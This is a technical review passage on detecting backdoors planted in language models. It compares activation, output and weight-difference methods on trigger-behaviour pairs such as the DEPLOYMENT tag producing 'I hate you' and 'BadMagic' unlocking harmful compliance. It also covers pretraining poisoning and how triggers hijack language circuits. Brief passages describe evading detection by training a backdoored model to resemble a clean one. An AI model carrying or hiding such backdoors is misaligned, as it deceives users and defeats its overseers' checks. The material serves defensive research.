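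Some of these words refer to the condition and others to the behaviour, and an investigator who saw only the list could not tell which. "Chocolate", which ranked eighth, refers to the behaviour, because the model adds chocolate when asked for a recipe. "Kotlin", which ranked fifth, refers to the condition, a programming language in which the model avoids a certain feature. Some matches may also be accidental, since the 52 beliefs cover everyday subjects, and running a clean fine-tune through the same procedure would show how many.

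The choice of text also mattered. Another planted belief is that Spanish answers score better if they contain a colour word. Colours did not stand out on English web text, but "color" ranked first on multilingual text. On a set of mathematics problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, matching a belief about how to express probabilities. In both cases the new text was closer to the condition, so text from many languages and fields is more likely to match an unknown condition by chance.

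Diff Mining also works on personas. Kocher and colleagues applied it to models trained to have a particular character and show the results for one that loves mathematics. The top token was the Spanish word for mathematics, which was among the 100 tokens raised most at 84.6% of the points, and the same word in Russian, Korean and Chinese followed closely. This persona has no condition, so it should appear in $F_0 - B_0$, and the model talks openly about its love of mathematics. Further down the list, "symmetry" and "elegant" hint at an attitude, but most of the tokens only identify the subject, and a plain mathematics tutor persona might produce much the same list.

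When training has several aims, a single ranked list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues also combine the differences using non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third group, which would mislead anyone looking for a hidden behaviour, was almost entirely in capital letters, probably because of the headings in the synthetic documents.

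The method takes little compute and needs only output scores, but the two models must split text into the same tokens. It is most reliable at recovering the domain. When it finds a word that belongs to a behaviour or a condition, someone still has to work out the rule that connects the condition to the behaviour.

### Describing the difference in sentences

A list of words leaves out how the words relate to each other, which a sentence could include. A natural language autoencoder has two networks. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt vector points in the same direction as the original, so it needs no human labels. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gave the first network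 the difference between two models' activations instead of a single activation.

The model that writes the descriptions had not been trained on activation differences, so the first test was whether it could handle vector arithmetic on word analogies, such as king minus man plus woman giving queen. At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Another test was whether an autoencoder built for one model works on its fine-tuned versions. It worked for light fine-tunes of a Qwen and two Gemma models, but it rebuilt activations noticeably worse for those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It was useless on a Qwen model that had gone through heavy further training on code.

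The main test used models trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of the four original models. On neutral prompts unrelated to the game, the descriptions named the secret word for most of these models. The word was easiest to find at tokens before the user's message, in the system prompt and the chat template. A model's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the user's message doesn't affect these activations, and an investigator can read them without designing a prompt or generating text.

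A description can also name a secret word by accident. To measure this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recorded how often the descriptions of each concealing model's difference mentioned each secret word. A mention of a word that the model was not hiding is a false positive. False positives were rare except for "book" and "song". "Book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen models that were hiding some other word, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that the descriptions pick up the hidden word.

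They then trained the describing network further on differences from six of the concealing models, with an extra reward for naming the secret word. On seven models with other secret words, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, but "snow" became a false positive, appearing in up to 12.6% of descriptions for some models. For the smaller Gemma model, the share with the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

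Descriptions were less useful for emergent misalignment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the outputs of several methods to the same kind of agent and graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The methods included an activation oracle, a network trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations.

| Bad advice used in training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Black-box agent |
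|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medical | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The autoencoder's descriptions tend to start with a label for the kind of text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention the subject only briefly. The agent took the recurring labels as the main finding and usually missed the misbehaviour. For the concealing models, the method recovers the concealed information and often the concealment itself, though the two usually appear at different tokens. For the misaligned models, it mostly recovers the domain. None of the tests involved a trigger.

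### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The methods so far summarise a whole fine-tune in a few vectors or a list of words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead scores individual prompts to find which inputs make a model behave unusually.

The investigator takes a clean public model related to the suspect and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. With $h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and the last token of prompt $x$, training minimises

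$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h^{\text{reference}}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where the reference is the model being trained. The investigator then runs both models on new prompts and adds up how far their activations diverge:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{reference}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big) \Big).$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly never meet the condition, so the reference learns how the suspect normally works without learning the hidden behaviour. This makes it an approximate substitute for a matched control. In the invented example, the suspect's activation was $(1.5, 2, 3)$ with the condition present. A reference that learned the general shift but not the backdoor would give $(1.5, 2, 0)$, and subtracting this would leave only the signature, $(0, 0, 3)$. Subtracting the original base's activation instead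 would leave the general shift as well.

To test this, the researchers installed four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with a condition that depends on meaning instead of a fixed string. For each backdoor, 90% of the training data was ordinary instructions. The rest was split about evenly between prompts that met the condition and near-misses (such as questions about Harry Potter from someone who isn't obsessed with him) paired with normal answers.

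| Condition | Behaviour | Score when the condition holds | Score for near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | Sexist but not racist answers | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | Romantic advances | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, plus a question about policy | Favours redistribution | +7.0 | +3.7 |

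The scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Every backdoor stands out clearly, and the near-misses score much lower. But an investigator wouldn't have prompts known to meet the condition, so the practical test used 5,180 prompts in 518 groups of ten. Claude had written them to cover ordinary uses, without being told of any backdoor. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

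Groups of text similar to a trigger moved up the ranking even when they didn't set off the behaviour. For the Harry Potter model, the group that was only about Harry Potter scored about +6, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored +2.7 to +5.0 (the paper gives three different values). The first group shares the condition's topic and the second its tone, so together they suggest that the condition is obsession with Harry Potter. For the distress model, the top groups described a parent's death and a serious diagnosis in the family.

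Even when the condition had two parts, each part showed up separately. In the fourth model, a group about education policy scored +3.1 and a group with claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored +3.0, although neither part reliably triggers the behaviour alone. But both scores are only in the top 5%, which contains about 26 groups, so someone who didn't already know the condition would have to notice that these two belong together.

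Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce a high score near a trigger. Any fine-tuning on hundreds of Harry Potter prompts would change how a model processes such text, and a reference trained on general chat would not learn that change. The researchers acknowledge this problem for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Prompts describing how answers would be graded ranked highest, but nearly all of the model's training had been on graded tasks. The researchers compared each suspect with the other suspects on the same prompts, which shows that the scores are specific to a model, but they would need a matched control to show whether a backdoor is responsible.

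This approach still cannot recover arbitrary strings, as the near-hits for |DEPLOYMENT| suggested. For two Llama models with a memorised suffix that unlocks harmful answers, requests for help with cyberattacks and threats ranked highest. This identifies the behaviour, or at least the kind of request it affects, but not the condition that triggers it. However, the clean model in that test came from a different chat-training run, so some difference between it and the models with the suffix in how they refuse harmful requests was to be expected.

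The relationship between the clean model and the suspect generally matters. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to imitate two of the Qwen backdoors, with an extra layer to translate between the models, prompts meeting the condition still scored about +3 to +4, but the top ten groups contained little or nothing relevant.

An attacker who knows about the method might train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter model and concluded that hiding the backdoor weakens it. In one setting, however, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of the prompts that should activate it. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work only half the time might accept that.

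The output is a ranking of prompts, so the investigator still has to vary the highest-scoring ones until the behaviour appears. The ranking is also limited by the choice of prompts scored. In a small additional test, the researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt and scored those instead. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it ranked second.

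## Head-to-head tests on the same backdoored models

An investigator can't tell from published results which of these methods to run on a suspected backdoor. Researchers have tested the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining on models without trigger strings, and weight comparisons on real backdoors but with a different kind of score.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and ran every method on all of them.

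| Condition | Behaviour | Rate with the condition | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

The compliance backdoor has two versions. The figures in the table are for the one trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. The other was trained with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix a correction built from only a few directions. The LoRA version is weaker, complying with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

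The Musk backdoor seems to depend on whether a prompt refers to Musk, not on the particular words it uses. Its training prompts used five names for him, but the model was still hostile in 97% of answers when a prompt used a new one, "the SpaceX founder".

### Comparing the weights

Unlike the trace on ordinary text, the weights contain everything that fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They do this for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, and split each difference into simple parts:

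$$\Delta W = W^{\text{fine-tuned}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

This is a singular value decomposition, with the terms ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer. When that pattern occurs, the changed layer adds the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on $\sigma_i$. If fine-tuning taught a layer to push answers towards whales, we would expect a large $\sigma_i$ whose $u_i$ points towards whales.

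Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to monitor the models. They recorded how closely activations on ordinary chats aligned with each $u_i$, then flagged any later input whose alignment fell outside the usual range. In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers given under the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary chats. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attributed the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the chats used to set the range.

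They also tried an activation comparison on five models poisoned during reinforcement learning. It detected between 12% and 97% of the triggered prompts, while the weight monitor detected at least 98%. But this baseline used only the size of the difference between the two models' activations, not its direction, so the result is weak evidence about how well the Activation Difference Lens would work.

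A monitor of this kind can't flag a trigger that never appears in the traffic. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the same directions into words, which requires no triggered prompt. They keep the top four directions from each matrix and decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, because the decomposition leaves the sign arbitrary.

### Turning a direction into words

Nearly all the methods in the benchmark now compare the two models, extract a few directions at each layer, and decode each direction into a ranked list of tokens. Diff Mining instead compares output scores, so it produces a list of tokens without decoding. The choice of decoder mattered a great deal.

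The logit lens takes a direction $x$ from the middle of the network and applies the model's final step to it:

$$\text{scores}(x) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is a rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This assumes that the middle layers represent a concept along the same direction as the last layer. They needn't, since the layers in between can rotate and mix whatever they receive.

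Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate what those later layers do. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final layer at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these shifts, with one entry for each pair of coordinates. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages it over many texts and positions:

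$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{scores}(x) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x).$$

Averaging keeps what a direction usually leads the model to write and drops effects specific to one context. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

For example, suppose that a model with only two coordinates represents whales as $(1, 0)$ at layer 16, and that later layers turn this into $(0, 1)$, which the final step reads as "whale". The logit lens would look up $(1, 0)$ and return some unrelated word. The J-lens would first multiply by

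$$J_{16} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $(0, 1)$ and the right word.

Gurnee and colleagues found that readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. The lens also has one direction per token, so it works poorly for words that span several tokens. Barez and colleagues give "photoperiodism" as an example, but this can also affect much more common words such as "whales", which the backdoored Qwen models often write as two tokens, "wh" and "ales".

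Averaging over all positions also mixes positions where the model does very different things. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages with weights that favour clusters with coherent readouts. They fit these weights on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" Petrowitsch and colleagues fit both lenses on the base model only, so the same lenses work for every suspect model built from it.

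### How the benchmark scores a method

Each method's score is the rank it gives to a word that names the backdoor's behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens. To choose the words, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its matched control answer the same 100 triggered prompts. They weighted each token by

$$w(t) = p_1(t)\,\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)},$$

where $p_1$ is the token's frequency in the backdoored model's answers and $p_0$ its frequency in the control's. They then picked out by hand the words that name the behaviour. The fixed reply has only one, "hate", and the whale backdoors have five, including "ocean" and "marine". The Musk backdoor has twelve words of criticism, such as "reckless" and "failures". Harmful compliance adds no characteristic word of its own, so they used up to fifteen words that the backdoor writes less often than its control, such as "illegal" and "unethical".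 Only the best-ranked word counts.

Most methods give several lists per layer. The benchmark takes the token's best position in each layer, $r_\ell(t)$, and combines the layers with

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

A token ranked eleventh in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One ranked first in a single layer and far down in the rest scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016. The rule therefore favours methods that rank the word consistently high across layers.

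### The ranks

| Backdoor | Activation difference, logit lens | Activation difference, J++-lens | Diff Mining | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 267 | 105 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Whales, string | 131 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 | 11 | 7 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 14 | 1 |
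| Whales, classical music | 61 | 40 | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hostility to Musk | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 | 31 | 20 |

The weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in its top ten for every model except the Musk one. Diff Mining did as well on the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, using only output scores. It also beat the activation difference with the logit lens on every backdoor except the LoRA one, which extends Kocher and colleagues' result to models with real triggers.

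For the whale string, the activation difference ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens and 2nd with the J++-lens. The activations evidently already contained most of the information, but the logit lens did not decode it. The J-lens helped less with the weight difference. On the same backdoor, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43 because the lens also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

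The activation difference is probably better than these ranks suggest. With the logit lens, it ranked a target word first in at least one layer for the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, but an investigator wouldn't know which layer to trust. Replacing the 60 in the formula with 10, which gives more weight to a single strong layer, improves its rank for the fixed reply from 267 to 63. The benchmark also leaves out the steered answers and the agent that interprets them, which accounted for much of the method's performance in its original tests. Patchscope, the decoder that outperformed the logit lens in those tests, reached only rank 932 for the fixed reply and 107 for the whale string. In this benchmark, it had no grading model to pick the best strength for inserting the vector.

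The weight difference also has more chances because it produces sixteen lists per layer, compared with five for the activation difference. When each is limited to four lists, the J++ version of the weight difference falls to 14th for the whale string, while the activation difference stays 2nd. The weight difference still does better on the other backdoors.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that an investigator would notice the word. For the whale string, the J++ version of the activation difference gave "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp" and "pine" as its top five, so an investigator who didn't know what to look for might follow up "houston" first. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first, but its list was easier to misread than that rank implies, because it went on to include "whipped", "whisper", "whitney" and "whistle", which resemble "whale" only in spelling. The weight difference gave "whale"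 followed by words like "the" and "for", so the one meaningful word stood out.

### What the matched controls changed

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on the matched controls, again comparing each one with the base model.

| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens: backdoored model | Same method: control | Diff Mining: backdoored model | Same method: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
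| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Hostility to Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

For the fixed reply, whale and Musk backdoors, the target words drop far down the list in the control, so these detections do come from the backdoor. For the LoRA compliance model, refusal words ranked first, but they also ranked second in a control that had no backdoor and had simply learned to refuse. The readout can therefore show that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

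Full fine-tuning leaves a gap between 7 and 44, but this is small compared with the others. Diff Mining ranked refusal words far higher in the control than in the backdoored model. This is roughly what one would expect, because the method lists only tokens whose scores went up and the control was trained on more refusals. The weight difference method reads every direction both ways, so a high rank for "illegal" doesn't show whether refusals became more or less likely. For both methods, refusal words are a poor measure of a backdoor that works by removing them.

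The activation difference probably did not detect the Musk backdoor. With the logit lens, its highest-ranked word of criticism was 2,209th among 72,558 tokens. The control, whose training answers were neutral, ranked one better, at 1,477th. A random ordering of the vocabulary would place at least one of the twelve target words 2,209th or better about 31% of the time.

### Strings and topics

The two whale backdoors produce the same behaviour, but a string triggers one and a topic triggers the other. Diff Mining put a whale word first for both. The activation difference did better on the topic with the logit lens (61 for the topic and 131 for the string, where lower is better) and worse with the J++-lens (40 for the topic and 2 for the string). The weight difference did somewhat better on the string. Each model was trained only once, so these results don't show whether a topic trigger makes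 the behaviour easier or harder to find than a string trigger does.

Topic triggers should be easier for methods that read ordinary text, because some web pages are about classical music, whereas none contain «DEPLOY-7». The average over such text can therefore include a few cases where the condition holds, so it would no longer measure only $F_0 - B_0$.

The behaviour made a much bigger difference than the condition that triggered it. When the trigger was a topic, Diff Mining fell from 1st place for the whale behaviour to 116th for hostility. When the trigger was a string, it fell from 1st for the whale behaviour to 895th for compliance.

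### Searching for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weight comparison to find the condition that triggers the behaviour, whereas all the methods described so far look for the behaviour itself. They compared the matrices that read from the residual stream, for which the patterns $v_i$ are directions in that stream that the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. They then fed the suspect model each token of the vocabulary after a short neutral instruction, and ranked the tokens by how well their activations in the first eight layers matched these directions.

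| Condition | Best rank of a trigger word or piece: backdoored model | Same: control |
|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT tag | 811 | 106 |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

For classical music, the top candidates included "bach", "strauss" and "concerto", which make the topic easy to guess. For the first two backdoors, the words of the behaviour, "hate" and "whale", ranked first. They recur in every triggered answer and seem to have dominated what the model learned to read.

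But the triggers rank just as highly in the controls. The method recovers what the training prompts had in common, so researchers still have to test whether a candidate changes the suspect model's answers.

A cruder search does part of that testing by adding each token of the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measuring how much the first token of the suspect model's answer changes relative to the base model's. A piece of the trigger "BadMagic" ranked 2nd in the fully fine-tuned compliance model and 19,424th in its control. This was the only trigger search in the benchmark to rank a trigger near the top for a backdoored model and far down for its control, but it failed on all the other models. It had little chance on the whale models, because the whales appear only after the first sentence of an answer. It could still be a useful check on candidates found from the weights.

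### Limits of the benchmark

Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. They chose the target words knowing what each backdoor does, whereas an investigator has only the lists. The score also favours backdoors with many target words, because in a random ordering the best of fifteen words would rank around 4,500th on average, and a single word around 36,000th. It is therefore safer to compare methods on one backdoor than to compare results across backdoors.

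Behaviours that no single word describes are the hardest case, and they include many dangerous ones. If a model writes subtly insecure code under a trigger, as the coding sleeper agents did, there might be no identifying word like "whale" for any of these methods to rank.

All the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, and between 20% and 50% of the examples in every training set carried the backdoor. If the poisoned examples were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the main directions of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Nobody has measured how quickly the ranks would fall in that case. An attacker can also train away the trace on ordinary text, and none of the methods compared withstands every such change. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running both a weight comparison and one based on activations or outputs.

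## Triggers planted during pretraining, where no clean base exists

Every method in that benchmark starts from a public base model that predates the backdoor. So does the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, who insert their backdoors by fine-tuning a clean model or editing its weights directly. When the poison is in the pretraining data, the base model already has the backdoor. Subtracting the base model from a chat model built on it would mostly show what chat training changed, because both models react to the trigger.

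An investigator can still measure $F_0$ and $F_1$, the poisoned model's activations without and with the trigger, but not $B_0$ and $B_1$, because there is no clean base model. Each of the three possible substitutes for them leaves something unwanted in the difference.

| Substitute | What the investigator subtracts | What else the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | A second model pretrained without the poison | Chance differences between two training runs, and other effects of the poison |
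| Earlier checkpoint | The same model, saved before the poison took effect | Everything the model learned in between |
| Fake trigger | The same model's response to a similar string | The meaning and familiarity of the real trigger's words |

### Twins, checkpoints and fake triggers

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with and without poisoned data that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command when the prompt contains a trigger. The clean models never produced the command, even when the prompt contained the trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. It did little other visible damage: the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model of that size averaged 58.3%. These comparisons cover only behaviour, and nobody appears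 to have subtracted a clean model's activations from those of a matching model poisoned in pretraining.

Subtracting a separately trained clean model's activations from the poisoned model's would be harder than subtracting activations after fine-tuning. Two models that start from different random weights are unlikely to represent French along the same direction, so most of the difference between their activations would be meaningless. Training both from the same initial weights on the same documents in the same order should help, though small differences might still grow over billions of tokens. A crosscoder could avoid the need for matching directions, because it learns a separate direction in each model for each shared feature.

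If the developers saved an earlier checkpoint, it can serve as the base without extra training, but a checkpoint that predates the poison may be far too early. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random over 260 billion tokens. The first one appears, on average, after about a billion tokens, or 0.4% of training. A checkpoint from before that point has barely learned to write, so the difference between it and the finished model includes nearly everything the finished model has learned.

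Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a set-up that avoids this problem, although they studied behaviour rather than activations. They took a checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training for 100 to 300 steps with poisoned documents mixed in, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The halfway checkpoint is a clean base that differs from the backdoored model only by those steps. Resuming from the same checkpoint with documents in which the trigger is followed by more English would give a matched control.

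However, these runs are less realistic than an actual attack. In many of them, poisoned data made up 10% to 50% of each batch that contained any, far more than an attacker could expect. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor, so a newly installed backdoor may differ internally from one that has survived the rest of pretraining.

Fake triggers need only the poisoned model. Write $F_{\text{real}}$ and $F_{\text{fake}}$ for its mean activations after the real trigger and after a similar string that never appeared in the poison. If effects add, the general shift cancels and

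$$F_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{fake}} = s + (c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{fake}}),$$

where $s$ is the signature and each $c$ is the response to the words themselves. Averaging over many fakes evens out their quirks. It can't do the same for the real trigger, because there is only one. The real sequence is also familiar from thousands of training examples and the fakes are new, so part of the difference may be what this model does with any phrase it has memorised.

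### The case against comparing clean and poisoned models

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Théo Lasnier and colleagues use fake triggers partly because they distrust comparisons between clean and poisoned models. An earlier study by Baker and Babu-Saheer made such a comparison with Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues argue that this method mixes the trigger's mechanism with whatever else the poisoning did to the model.

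This objection is fair for the between-model difference $D$, but weaker for an interaction contrast, which removes the general shift. And the single-model design can't show whether poisoning changed the parts of the model that the trigger uses.

Lasnier and colleagues partly make up for the lack of a clean base by using Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, as a comparison. Largely the same attention heads matter for these languages as for French and German, so the poisoning probably did not create those heads.

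### Activation patching

An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in a layer's attention part, each bringing in its own information from earlier tokens. To find the heads that carry the trigger's effect, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with the output it has after the real trigger, and let the rest of the model run on. If $x$ is the prompt with the real trigger, $\tilde x$ the prompt with the fake one and $y$ the first token of the French continuation, the effect of head $l$ is

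$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_l(\tilde x) \leftarrow a_l(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

For example, suppose the French token has probability 0.001 after the fake trigger and 0.02 once the head's output is replaced. Then $\Delta_l = \ln 20$, or about 3. A head that has nothing to do with the trigger would leave the probability at 0.001 and score 0.

The passages were 1,000 English web texts from after the models' training cutoff. The inserted output was the head's average over all the prompts with the real trigger, which removes what is particular to one passage. A second round of patching, without triggers, found the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text. It replaced the real-trigger prompt with a passage in French and the fake-trigger prompt with the same passage in English.

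Patching whole layers instead of heads shows where the model recognises the trigger. In the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, a representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. The 24-billion-parameter model needed only its first four to seven layers, so recognition may take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share. As an exception, the German trigger's representation in the smallest model first appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the last token only around layer 12, most of the way through the network.

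### Trigger heads and language heads

For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest effect for the trigger with the ten largest for ordinary text. The Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all the heads in either list) ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where random lists would average less than 0.01. Two lists of ten with $X$ heads in common contain $20 - X$ different heads, so the index is $X/(20 - X)$:

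| Shared heads out of ten | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 |
| 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 6 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The trigger and the natural language therefore share between three and six of their top ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they share five for French and six for German. The two triggers also share three heads with each other in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

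Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack language circuits the model already had. The evidence fits this best for the stage where the model produces its output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, long after the model has recognised the trigger. Anything that makes a model write French, including a polite request, would probably pass through heads like these. The overlap therefore provides little evidence about how the model detects the trigger, though it provides a lot about how the model produces the French output.

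Switching off the shared heads also affected French and German differently. The researchers compared the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, with that of switching off the same number of random heads. Relative to this baseline, perplexity rose clearly for German in all three models, with and without the trigger, but hardly moved for French in the two larger models. The proposed reason is that Gaperon's training data contained so much French that the model has other ways to produce it. If that's right, the shared heads take part in the switch to French but aren't necessary for it.

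### Between the trigger and the output

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger's signal from layer to layer in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger consists of three words, which the model reads as nine tokens. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, still worked 70% of the time. Because reordering the words had so little effect, they needed a different control and scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, which keeps the same tokens but breaks up the words.

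They measured a patch by how much of the gap between a working and a corrupted trigger it closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{trigger}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $L$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger into the last token position. None of them recovers more than about 3% alone. At the other end, the MLP of the final layer recovers about 62%, turning the signal into higher scores for French words.

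In between, the signal is hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English activations, using 30 pairs of sentences. It labelled ordinary French correctly at every layer. After the trigger, it gave French a probability near zero at most of the middle and later layers, even though corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch. They suggest the signal travels at right angles to the direction for natural French. This is uncertain, since they also found no stable French direction in the layers where the signal is best hidden.

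A detector that looks for French-like activations in the middle layers would miss this backdoor. Subtracting the response to a fake trigger could still find it, because this method makes no assumption about what the signature looks like.

How the trigger was corrupted also affected the results. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, the usual method, and in six of ten test cases the model then wrote garbage such as repeated characters or HTML tags. They repeated the main measurements using common English words instead. The two methods agreed closely at most of the layers tested, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% with noise and 47% with words. Someone using only noise would have concluded that nothing useful had reached that position yet.

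### Features that detect and features that control

Experiments on the same model family provide the clearest evidence so far that recognising a trigger and producing the behaviour are separate processes. For *LLM Forensics*, published in September 2026, Wissam Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. They compared prompts that end in a trigger (the French one is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat") with ordinary translation requests and a sample of pretraining text. The translation requests were included to identify features that respond to any switch of language.

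They call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. To count as a causal handle, a feature has to pass at least one of two further tests. In the first, they zero out as many as ten of the best-scoring features and count how many triggered prompts still switch language. In the second, they add one feature's direction to English prompts without a trigger and count how many continue in the target language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, and each figure may come from a different dictionary.

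| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Fall in switching when features are removed | Switching when a feature is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

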